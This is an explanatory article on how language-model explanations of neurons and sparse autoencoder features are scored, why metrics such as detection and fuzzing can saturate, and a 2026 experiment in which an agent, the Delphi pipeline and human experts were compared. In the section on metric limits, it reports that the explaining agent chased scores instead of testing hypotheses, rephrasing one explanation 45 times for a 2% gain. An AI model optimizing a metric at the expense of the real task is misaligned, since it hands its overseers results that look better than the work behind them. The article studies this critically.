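# Saturation of automated scoring metrics for neural feature explanations

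## How explanations of neural features are written and scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what individual parts of a neural network respond to. One model writes a short description, another uses it to predict how the part will behave on other text, and the accuracy of those predictions serves as the description's score. Researchers use these scores to compare ways of writing descriptions and ways of dividing networks into parts, at a scale no human could review. In a small experiment in 2026, an agent with investigative tools scored no better than a pipeline that wrote each description in one pass, and human experts scored worse than both. How to interpret that result depends a good deal on how the scores work.

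### Neurons, latents and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer. Its value on a token is its activation, and it "fires" on a token when that value is above zero. Some neurons are easy to describe because they fire on one kind of thing. Many are polysemantic, meaning they fire in several unrelated contexts, and these may have no short description.

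Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to get around this with a second, small network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the vector $\mathbf{x}$ of activations at some point in the model and computes a much longer list of coefficients, $\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$, where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions, $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i \mathbf{f}_i$. Training minimises

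$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, so nearly all of them are zero on any given token. Each direction, together with its coefficient, is called a latent, and the coefficient is the latent's activation. Here "feature" means either a neuron or an SAE latent, because the scoring methods treat both the same way.

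SAEs can have too many latents for people to label by hand. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes one with 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4.

### The explain-and-score loop

The standard procedure predates the SAE work by a few months. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues built it at OpenAI for ordinary neurons, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the three models involved: a subject, an explainer and a simulator. The subject was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers ran it on 50,000 passages and, for each neuron, picked out the 20 passages with the highest activations. GPT-4, as the explainer, read passages like these with the activations attached and wrote a short explanation.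 GPT-4 also served as the simulator. In that role, it read the explanation and some text, without the true activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored.

OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons in the model. Just over 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the subject model's output changed. This test took too much compute for routine use. Atkinson and Feucht report that the team found plain correlation to be a reasonable proxy and mostly used that.

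Cunningham and colleagues applied the loop to SAE latents. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. Another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which is lower than an explanation with no predictive value would be expected to score.

Papers in this literature often mention two tools, Delphi and Neuronpedia. Delphi is an open-source pipeline from EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, which released the first version in July 2024 as sae-auto-interp. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the later version. Its explainer, Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, receives 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with delimiters around the firing tokens and their strengths listed underneath. The prompt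 specifies a short explanation. Neuronpedia is a public website that stores explanations and scores, and where anyone can inspect features, try prompts on them and use them to steer models. Its server runs a fork of Delphi's predecessor, according to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), and its *oai_token-act-pair* explainer is OpenAI's 2023 method, which the developer Johnny Lin adapted to newer models.

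The loop has changed little since then. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training better SAEs, the explainer reads 15 passages per latent, and a separate model, GPT-5-mini, predicts whether the latent fires on 15 unseen passages.

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and embedding

Simulation is the original score. Let $a_{st}$ be the true activation on token $t$ of passage $s$, let $\hat a_{st}$ be the simulator's prediction, and let bars denote means over all tokens. The score is the Pearson correlation, which Chen writes out as OpenAI's code computes it, with the tokens of all passages pooled:

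$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is the score expected by chance. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves $r$ unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern of activations right but not their scale.

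The choice of passages matters as much as the formula. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a typical protocol:

1. Cut 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, record the feature's activation on every token, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, which writes the explanation.
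3. Have GPT-3.5 simulate the feature on five other high-activation fragments and on five random fragments in which the activation varies at least a little.
4. Correlate the simulated values with the true ones.

This is "top-and-random" sampling. The top half is included because features fire so rarely that a small random sample may contain no activity, which would leave the correlation undefined. Including it also makes the explanation look better than it is. Atkinson and Feucht note that OpenAI's scores on random passages alone were quite low, and that the top-and-random scores looked more encouraging.

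Paulo and colleagues start from a different idea of what an explanation is for. An SAE latent is at zero nearly all the time, so most of what there is to predict is whether it fires, and an explanation ought to work as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a shuffled batch of five passages and marks each passage 1 or 0, according to whether it contains what the explanation describes. The scorer need not find the right token. Each verdict is a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN), and three quantities follow from the counts:

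$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Precision is the share of "yes" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of activating passages that the scorer correctly identifies. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-activating passages correctly identified. It is used because test sets often contain many more passages of one kind than the other. EleutherAI's first version used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and only 20 random non-activating ones. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 71% of these passages, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as chance.

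Fuzzing applies the same yes-or-no question to tokens. The scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked by delimiters and judges whether those tokens are the ones the explanation describes. Pipelines differ in how they make the incorrectly marked items. EleutherAI's 2024 version used activating passages but marked tokens on which the feature does not fire. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score instead marks random tokens in 100 non-activating passages and pairs this set with 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range. Both use balanced accuracy. EleutherAI reported that its scorer "utterly fails" on the incorrectly marked items and suspected that the task was too hard.

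The embedding score uses a small encoder instead of a chat model. The encoder, which had 400 million parameters in the version Paulo and colleagues used, turns each passage into a vector $\mathbf{d}$ and the explanation into a query vector $\mathbf{q}$. The method then ranks the passages by cosine similarity to the explanation, $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}/(\|\mathbf{q}\|\|\mathbf{d}\|)$. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. A score of 0.5 is again chance level.

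Researchers have moved away from simulation largely because of its cost. With Llama 70b as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost per 100,000 features at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation cost $3,600 in its cheaper form and $18,700 when the model predicts token by token. Embedding cost about $50.

The four scores are correlated but not interchangeable. Across 800 explanations, simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing, 0.44 with detection and 0.28 with embedding. In the same paper, an explanation about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where the scorer recognised the marked verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because the explanation was too vague about context to pick out the right passages. Another, about URLs with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because it is easy to tell a marked link from marked ordinary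 text, but 0.19 on simulation, because it is hard to predict which part of the link activates the feature.

The same metric name can refer to different calculations, so a detection score of 0.8 in one paper may not be the same quantity as 0.8 in another. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports detection and fuzzing as AUC instead of balanced accuracy. The widely used benchmark SAEBench has a detection-style test scored as the share of correct predictions, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

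### A worked example: "stop" after "don't" or "won't"

EleutherAI uses a simple feature to show how an explanation can go wrong. The feature fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". An explanation can be too broad ("the word 'stop'") or too narrow ("'stop' after 'don't'"). Here are ten invented passages, the first four of which activate the feature:

1. Please don't stop the music yet.
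2. They don't stop for lunch anymore.
3. The rain won't stop before evening.
4. My phone won't stop buzzing today.
5. The bus stop is across town.
6. We had to stop for fuel.
7. Trains stop here only on Sundays.
8. The museum opens at ten tomorrow.
9. Copper conducts heat better than steel.
10. Her cousin moved to Lisbon recently.

This example assumes that the scorer applies each explanation without error. Under the broad explanation, it answers "yes" to passages 1 to 7, which gives four true positives, three false positives and three true negatives. Recall is 4/4, precision is 4/7, and balanced accuracy is ½(1 + 3/6) = 0.75. Under the narrow explanation, it answers "yes" only to passages 1 and 2. Precision is 1, recall is 2/4, and balanced accuracy is ½(½ + 1), again 0.75. For the simulation score, each word counts as a token, the feature has the value 1 on "stop" in the first four passages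 and 0 everywhere else, and the simulator predicts 1 wherever the explanation applies.

| Explanation | Precision, all ten | Recall, all ten | Balanced accuracy, all ten | Balanced accuracy without 5–7 | Simulation, all ten | Simulation without 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Too broad | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Too narrow | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

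With all ten passages, both faulty explanations lose points for their faults. Without passages 5 to 7, the broad explanation ties with the correct one on every measure, and the narrow explanation scores no better than before.

A real test set usually looks like the version without passages 5 to 7. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data and that random non-activating passages are very diverse, so any particular word is unlikely to appear in them. To take hypothetical but plausible numbers, if one non-activating passage in 500 contains "stop" and one passage in 5,000 activates the feature, a test with 100 random non-activating passages has an 82% chance of including none that contain "stop". The expected balanced accuracy of the broad explanation is ½(1 + 0.998) = 0.999. In the whole corpus, though, ten non-activating passages contain "stop"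 for every passage that activates the feature, so the true precision of the broad explanation is about 0.09.

This is the bias toward recall. When the context is uncertain, the explainer's best strategy on such a test is to leave it out. Fuzzing does not help if the incorrect marks are on other words in the activating passages, because the feature activates on every "stop" in those passages.

Bills and colleagues had already encountered the problem in 2023. They credit Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were overly broad. Gao later explained that the neuron fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every "stop" still gets a high simulation score. Gao and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as larger SAEs produce rarer, more specific latents.

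Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned the worry into a general check. They took the correct labels for a unit, added false positives at random until the set of positive labels had doubled, and recorded how often each metric fell by more than 0.001. Correlation over uniformly sampled inputs fell for 99.9% of units, averaged over their vision and language settings. Balanced accuracy fell for only 54%, and correlation on a top-and-random mix for 60%. The arithmetic behind the balanced accuracy figure is short. If a feature fires on a share $p$ of inputs, doubling the labels leaves recall at 1 and lifts the false positive rate from 0 to $p/(1-p)$, so balanced accuracy drops by

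$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)} .$$

For a feature that fires on one input in ten, that is 0.056. For one that fires on one input in a thousand, it is 0.0005, which is too small for any practical test to detect, even though precision has halved in both cases.

Uniform sampling fixes the correlation in principle, but a rare feature then needs a huge number of passages, and Gao and colleagues found precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" with GPT-4 as the simulator. Choosing harder negatives takes less compute. EleutherAI experimented with passages that activate features whose directions lie close to that of the feature under test, but left the results in an appendix because the method did not properly handle features that fire together.

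### Three meanings of "saturation"

People use the word "saturation" for at least three different conditions of a metric.

The first is that scores are close to the maximum possible. Benchmark users usually mean this by "saturation", but for feature explanations it is weak evidence that the explanations are complete. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight SAE features with automated scores above 0.9 that did not fire on any of the new passages a model had generated to resemble their activating text. For three of them, the cause may be how the generated passages began. The other five seem to have incomplete explanations despite their almost perfect scores. Chen found that high scores can also come from clues in the test items that are unrelated to the explanation.

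The second condition is that scores plateau, meaning they stop rising when the explainer gets more resources. This can happen far below the maximum score. In the experiments of Paulo and colleagues, a random explanation had a median score of 0.51 on fuzzing, detection and embedding, while the pipeline's own explanations had medians of about 0.76, 0.74 and 0.68. Showing the explainer more examples raised scores slightly, and the gains then seemed to level off. A score of 0.74 is well below 1 but may be close to the score ceiling, which is the highest score that any explanation of a given feature could get from that scorer on that test. If the scorer misses four in ten activating passages however good the explanation is, and makes no other mistakes, the ceiling for balanced accuracy is 0.8.

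The third is that the metric no longer separates better explanations from worse ones. In the "stop" example without passages 5 to 7, the broad explanation and the correct one both get 1.00. This can also happen at lower scores. On the same test, the scorer that misses four activating passages in ten gives both explanations 0.8, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

From here on, "saturation" means this loss of separation, and "plateau" means only that scores have stopped rising. A plateau does not imply saturation, because a working metric should give equal scores if several explainers have found equally good explanations. The 2026 experiment raises the question of whether its similar scores belonged to explanations of similar quality, or whether some explanations were better in ways the test could not detect.

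## The experiment in which human experts scored below automated explainers

Parkhamchuk and Payne ran the experiment as a project in the autumn 2025 round of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs mentors with mentees for three months of remote, part-time AI safety research. They described it in a LessWrong post. They originally set out to find where Delphi's explanations go wrong and build an agent that avoids those mistakes, not to test the scores. They brought in human experts only after the agent failed to beat Delphi, to find out why.

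All the work used one subject model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and one SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on the model's activations at layer 20. Parkhamchuk and Payne recorded activations over 30 million tokens of text. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the explanations for both automated methods and was also the scorer.

### The audit of 50 Delphi explanations

Parkhamchuk and Payne audited the first 50 features in the SAE. For each one, they obtained an explanation from Delphi and another from a human, and they checked Delphi's against five criteria. In their view, a good explanation covers most of the feature's activations, takes one or two brief sentences, allows for edge cases and weaker activations, and draws a clear boundary around what it covers. It also includes the feature's effect on the model's output if that effect is clear. An explanation failed if it missed any of the five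 criteria.

Nineteen of the 50 explanations failed, or 38%. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted them into four types:

- **Sensitivity (7).** The explanation was too broad or too narrow.
- **Unrecognised output-centric features (7).** The explanation described the text that activates the feature, when the feature seemed to be better explained by what it makes the model say next.
- **Incorrectness (2).** Delphi explained feature 36 as "short substrings", for example, but the feature fires on tokens that end in "u".
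- **Poor readability (3).** The explanation was correct but unclear or too long, in one case 89 words.

The paper on SAE feature sensitivity described earlier uses "sensitivity" for a property of the feature, namely how reliably it fires on new text that resembles its activating examples. Here the word refers to a fault in the explanation, so the seven failures are not a measure of how reliably the features fire.

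The 38% figure depends on a demanding standard. Ten of the 19 failures concern readability or effects on output, which detection and fuzzing do not measure. An explanation can overlook what a feature does to the output and still predict fairly well where it fires. Only nine explanations, or 18% of the sample, failed because they described the activating pattern too broadly, too narrowly or incorrectly. The sample is also small. If the 50 features were drawn at random from the SAE, a 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 26% to 52%.

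All four types are faults in the explanation, and the scheme has no category for a feature that lacks any coherent pattern to explain. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes such a category. Three experts each gave a final diagnosis by hand to between 85 and 106 features of an SAE on Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from the same family, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest of the SAE's 16,384 features. This method classed 45–51% of the features as well explained. The most common failure by far was "noisy activation", in which a feature fires on examples that have nothing evident in common.

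The classifier's labels were poor, scoring 0.23 to 0.29 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, against a reference set that one author drew up with help from a language model. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and support the same conclusion. Excluding pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, noisy activation accounted for 16 of one expert's 21 failures, 20 of another's 29 and 25 of the third's 31. These are not random samples, because the system was designed to steer the experts toward ambiguous features. Still, some of Delphi's 19 failures may involve features that no explainer could have described well, and the audit had no way to record that.

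### The agent and the human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne built the agent's tools around the four failure types and modelled its workflow on how a researcher uses Neuronpedia. The agent looks at a feature's strongest activations, examples that activate it less strongly, and the tokens the feature makes the model more likely to produce. It forms a hypothesis, writes new passages to test it, scores a draft explanation and revises it.

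They found the hypothesis tester the most useful tool. It lets the agent write passages that should activate the feature, passages that should not, matched pairs that differ only in the element it suspects, and passages meant to refute its current hypothesis. For example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent tried sentences about music videos, which should not activate the feature if it responds to something more specific than the word. The results suggested that the feature responds to recorded evidence.

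Another tool steers the model by raising or lowering the feature's activation while it generates text. To choose a strength, the tool compares the steered and unsteered output using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Strengths of about 2 to 3 worked best, and higher strengths produced gibberish. Parkhamchuk and Payne designed this tool for output-centric features, but the agent rarely used it.

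Parkhamchuk and Payne also gave the agent tools to save observations and retrieve them before writing the final explanation. Long runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and the agent tended to lose track of its early findings. They say this simple form of memory consistently improved the result.

The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing explanations with their pipeline at $200 per million features, or $0.0002 each. The models and their prices differ, but that alone doesn't explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

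On some features, the agent's extra work produced a better explanation than Delphi's. Delphi had attributed feature 6 to the preposition "on", and the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns connected with television. On feature 20, the agent dropped Delphi's long list of tokens and identified a paragraph-break pattern that Delphi had missed. Both examples come from runs that targeted Delphi's failures, so they are not evidence of how often the agent does better.

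The human explainers were experts in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They worked in Neuronpedia, which let them test prompts and steer the model, and wrote their explanations to meet the same five criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne used in the audit.

### Detection, fuzzing and embedding results

The comparison covers 27 features for which all three methods had scores. The table gives mean scores in percent. The average is the unweighted mean of the three tests, and the last column counts the features on which each method scored highest.

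| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne report 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58 is a detection score, while the 82 and 84 are averages over all three tests. In the three-test averages, the humans trail the agent by 14.0 points and Delphi by 16.2. On detection alone, they trail by 22.9 and 27.1 points.

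Nearly all of the deficit comes from detection and fuzzing. The three embedding scores are within 1.6 points of each other. One possible reason is that detection and fuzzing require a yes or no answer for every item. A heavily qualified explanation may lead the scorer to answer "no" too often, even when the explanation names the right subject. The embedding score only ranks the passages, so this strictness would not lower it.

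The embedding score may also be insensitive to differences in explanation quality. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages, on a scale from 1 to 4, and compared the ratings with the automated scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.32 for embedding. So the near-tie on embedding is weak evidence that the human explanations were as good as the others.

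Parkhamchuk and Payne believe that the human experts' explanations were better but that the scorer could not apply them. They write that a feature's strongest activations often look clean, but the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. An explanation that covers the weaker activations needs qualifications, which they think the scorer handles poorly.

One problem with this account is that the tests Paulo and colleagues ran drew ten of the 100 activating passages for each feature from every tenth of the activation range, so an explanation had many chances to gain from covering weak activations correctly. The 27-feature comparison probably used a test of the same size, since the single-feature scores in the post come in steps of half a point, as they would with 200 passages. If it also sampled the whole range, either the scorer failed to use what the humans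 wrote about weak activations or the humans described them less accurately than they thought, and aggregate scores don't show which.

The humans' low average is not due to a few very bad explanations. The human explanation of feature 7 scored 30.5% on detection, far below chance, but leaving it out would raise the human mean only from 58.0% to 59.1%.

The agent and Delphi are much closer. They won equally often, and Delphi's average is 2.2 points higher, which suggests that it won by larger margins. Their scores have a correlation of 0.81 across the 27 features, which Parkhamchuk and Payne take to mean that the two methods converged on similar styles of explanation. The agent did drift toward Delphi's style as they revised its prompts, but the correlation is weak evidence of convergence. If some features are easier to explain than others, any two competent explainers will have correlated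 scores, however differently they write.

### Scores by token concentration

Parkhamchuk and Payne also grouped the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its single most common token. They call a feature narrow if it fires almost entirely on one token. A diffuse feature spreads its activation over many tokens.

| Class | Concentration | Features | Delphi | Agent | Human experts | Best |
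|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.5 or more | 5 | 89.5 | 91.6 | 70.0 | 91.6 |
| Moderate | 0.2–0.5 | 12 | 87.2 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 89.3 |
| Broad | 0.1–0.2 | 5 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 67.0 | 79.0 |
| Diffuse | below 0.1 | 5 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 59.5 | 76.7 |

The best score is 14.9 points lower for diffuse features than for narrow ones, several times the gap between the agent and Delphi. In this sample, then, the score depends more on the kind of feature than on which automated method explains it. However, three of the classes contain only five features each, so a 20-point change in one feature's score would move its class mean by 4 points.

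Two claims that Parkhamchuk and Payne make about this table do not match its numbers. They write that any method serves narrow features well and that the gap between methods grows as features become more diffuse. But the humans scored 70.0 on narrow features, 21.6 points below the agent, and their deficit against Delphi showed no steady trend, at 19.5, 17.0, 10.6 and 16.7 points from narrow to diffuse. Parkhamchuk and Payne also write that all three methods converge near the ceiling on difficult features. On diffuse features, the agent and Delphi are within 2.5 points of the best score, but the humans are 17.2 points below it.

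The "Best" column gives a rough idea of how much there was to gain by choosing well among the three explanations. Weighting it by the number of features in each class gives

$$\frac{5(91.6)+12(89.3)+5(79.0)+5(76.7)}{27}\approx 85.5 .$$

Always picking the highest-scoring of the three explanations would gain only 1.7 points over using Delphi every time, assuming that the column in Parkhamchuk and Payne's table takes the highest score on each feature and then averages within the class. The 1.7-point figure is calculated from that table, and Parkhamchuk and Payne do not report it themselves.

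Parkhamchuk and Payne label these best scores "score ceilings", but the best of three attempts does not establish the highest score any explanation could get. Another explainer might have done better, and a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the top-scoring result did outscore both Delphi and the agent. The small gain of 1.7 points applies only to these three sets of explanations.

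Parkhamchuk and Payne treat the lower best scores on diffuse features as weak evidence that the SAE is the limiting factor, because many of its features may have no clean one-sentence explanation. The evidence does seem weak, since token concentration measures how varied the activating tokens are, and a feature can be diffuse and still have a simple explanation. For example, a feature that fired on any expression of regret would activate on many different tokens. It might be harder for a scorer to recognise than a feature for the word "sorry", but that wouldn't mean the SAE was at fault.

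### Limits of the design

The 27 features are less than 0.2% of those in this SAE, which covers one layer of one small model. Parkhamchuk and Payne leave the complete methodology and the per-feature results to a longer report. They do not say in their post how many experts took part or how they chose the 27 features. The choice could matter a good deal, since a sample with many features that Delphi had explained badly would favour the other two methods.

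The post also gives no confidence intervals or results from repeated runs. This is a serious problem for the 2.2-point difference between Delphi and the agent, which could easily change with another draw of features. It matters less for the humans' deficit, because that gap is many times larger and the humans won only 1 of 27 comparisons.

Another limit is that Haiku both wrote explanations and judged them. Kim and colleagues also used one model in both roles, and they acknowledge that a model may favour its own explanations. They argue that the tests reduce this bias because the scorer classifies passages and never rates the quality of an explanation. This is a fair answer to the concern that a model prefers its own style, but Haiku may also interpret its own wording more accurately than a human's. When it writes "temporal contexts", it may have a particular range of passages in mind and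 apply the phrase to the same range when it judges. The humans nearly matched the automated explanations on the embedding test, which Haiku does not judge. Haiku's advantage in interpreting its own wording would produce that pattern, but so would an embedding test that is poor at detecting differences in quality. Scoring the same explanations with a model from another developer would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

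The post gives no independent support for the claim that the human explanations were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria, the experts wrote to meet them, and no blind panel rated the three sets of explanations. Such a panel might not have fully agreed. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the three experts reached Cohen's kappa values of 0.48 to 0.66 on features that more than one of them had labelled, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly on how strict to be in calling a feature well explained.

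Finally, the three explainers had different goals. The agent could score its drafts and revise them. Delphi received no scores as it wrote, but its published prompt calls for a short summary of the common pattern and lets the explainer leave out uninformative examples, which suits a yes-or-no test. The experts had to cover edge cases and describe effects on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne mention no scores that the experts could consult. Some of what the experts had to include could not have helped them on detection or fuzzing. For instance, a sentence about what text the model will produce next gives the scorer little help in classifying whether a passage activates the feature.

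## Four readings of the plateau

In the 2026 experiment, the agent only matched Delphi, and the human experts scored far below both. Researchers hold or lean toward four readings that would each explain at least one of these results. All of these researchers except Parkhamchuk and Payne were writing about automated scoring in general.

Some notation helps to keep the readings apart. For a given feature and test, let $S$ be the score of an explainer's explanation. Let $C$ be the score ceiling, here the highest score that any explanation of an allowed length could get from the actual scorer. Let $C^*$ be the highest score that any such explanation could get from an ideal scorer, one that applied every explanation without error. The shortfall from a perfect score then splits into three gaps:

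$$1-S=\underbrace{(1-C^*)}_{\text{feature}}+\underbrace{(C^*-C)}_{\text{scorer}}+\underbrace{(C-S)}_{\text{explainer}}$$

In an invented example, the best short explanation of a feature would get 0.90 from an ideal scorer, the actual scorer gives no explanation more than 0.84, and Delphi's explanation gets 0.82. The feature then accounts for 0.10 of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1.00, the scorer for 0.06 and the explainer for 0.02. Nobody can measure $C$ or $C^*$ directly, since that would mean trying every possible explanation. The equation also leaves out anything the test doesn't measure.

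### The metric is the limit

On this reading the metric has saturated. Either the scorer can't apply what makes an explanation better, or the test never asks about it.

After listing the strengths of the experts' explanations, Parkhamchuk and Payne write that "the scorer penalizes all of these qualities". They saw the same pressure on their agent, which neglected its steering tool because steering results did not improve detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement without investigating further. EleutherAI had similarly warned in 2024 that people do not always write explanations to get high fuzzing and detection scores, and that the explanations people find good might need different metrics.

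McCann (2026) formalizes the argument in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. If two features fire on exactly the same test passages and have the same explanation, they get the same detection score, because the score depends only on the explanation and on which passages activate the feature. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" therefore can't show that the phrase picks out a single feature. McCann expects pressure for high scores to push explainers toward generic wording that is true of a whole group of features.

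The proof establishes little, because if two features fire on the same passages, the shared explanation may be right for both. The argument is stronger for features that overlap without being identical, when the test contains few passages on which they differ. This is the "stop" problem again, with a neighbouring feature in place of the bus stop. McCann proposes testing an explanation on passages that activate only one of the two features. A phrase that fits both would then score about 0.5.

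*From Input to Output* (2026) addresses the other half of the complaint, that the tests leave things out. It scores three claims separately: what text activates the feature, what the feature makes the model output, and how the two are related. For the first claim, a language model writes passages that should activate the feature and closely related ones that should not.

### The features are the limit

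The plateau could also reflect a real limit. If many features have no short true explanation, competent explainers will all reach about the same score, and those scores will be accurate.

OpenAI stated an early form of this reading in 2023, as a caveat to its own method. It said that some neurons may have behaviour that is "impossible to describe succinctly", either because they represent many concepts or because they represent one that humans don't understand or have no word for. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), a critique of that method, closes by asking whether neurons are the best level of analysis and whether natural language is a good choice for explanations. The second question is closer to a complaint about the method than about the features.

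SAEs were supposed to help with this, but Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect they bring problems of their own. Besides polysemanticity, they name feature splitting, which spreads one concept over several features, and absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but doesn't fire in some arbitrary set of cases where another feature fires instead. A fully true explanation of such a feature would have to list the exceptions. They call their evidence for this reading weak.

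The word "short" matters a great deal here. With no limit on length, an explanation could list every activating passage, and $C^*$ would be 1 for any feature. With a limit, the loss is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a feature fires equally often in $m$ unrelated contexts, the explanation has room for $j$ of them, and an ideal scorer makes no mistakes. Recall is $j/m$, there are no false positives, and balanced accuracy is at most

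$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{j}{m}\right).$$

If a feature has four contexts and the explanation has room for only two, no explainer can score above 0.75, even if a better agent finds all four.

### The explainers are the limit

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* states the opposite view most clearly. Earlier studies mostly asked human and automated explainers for an explanation in a single attempt, and features that looked uninterpretable may only have been hard to explain that way. The paper's agents form hypotheses, run experiments on new text and revise. *SAGE* (2025) makes a similar case, but its agent tests and refines several explanations per feature instead of assuming that one is enough. The refinement loop in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) is meant to sharpen vague explanations, and it can also show that no single label is adequate.

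Training the explainer is another route. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), an explainer that only learns to imitate existing labels is limited by them. The paper's method instead uses activation scores as the reward, and each improved explainer produces better training data for the next round.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, supply what may be the best argument against inferring a ceiling from a plateau. Their method samples $k$ explanations and keeps the one that scores highest. The average winning score follows a power law that flattens toward an asymptote, which has the general form

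$$S_k = S_\infty - a\,k^{-b}.$$

$S_\infty$ is the limit of what one explainer reaches by sampling, not the ceiling on the score. When Choi and colleagues trained explainers on the winning explanations, the fitted asymptote rose.

OpenAI also leaned toward this reading, despite its caveat about complex neurons. It reported that larger explainers and rounds of counterexamples raised scores. GPT-4 still explained neurons worse than people did, which OpenAI took as a sign of room for improvement.

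Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the agent in the 2026 experiment tried to raise its scores instead of testing hypotheses, and kept refining bad hypotheses instead of starting over. On this reading, an agent with these faults could tie with Delphi well below the ceiling. The experts' low scores also fit, if they wrote without seeing how any draft scored.

### The scores can't show whether there is a limit

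The remaining reading is about evidence. It comes in two versions, which have different causes and need different remedies.

One reading is that the scores are too noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues treat reliability as a precondition for validity. Before asking whether a score captures interpretability, they argue, one should check that the same feature gets about the same score when arbitrary choices change, such as which passages the test samples. They warn that a steady average can hide large swings in the scores of individual features. They are concerned with comparisons between SAEs, but the argument also applies to comparisons between explainers. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the average automated score of a fixed SAE changed little from one random seed to another. Noise is therefore mainly a concern for single features and for small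 samples, such as a sample of 27 features.

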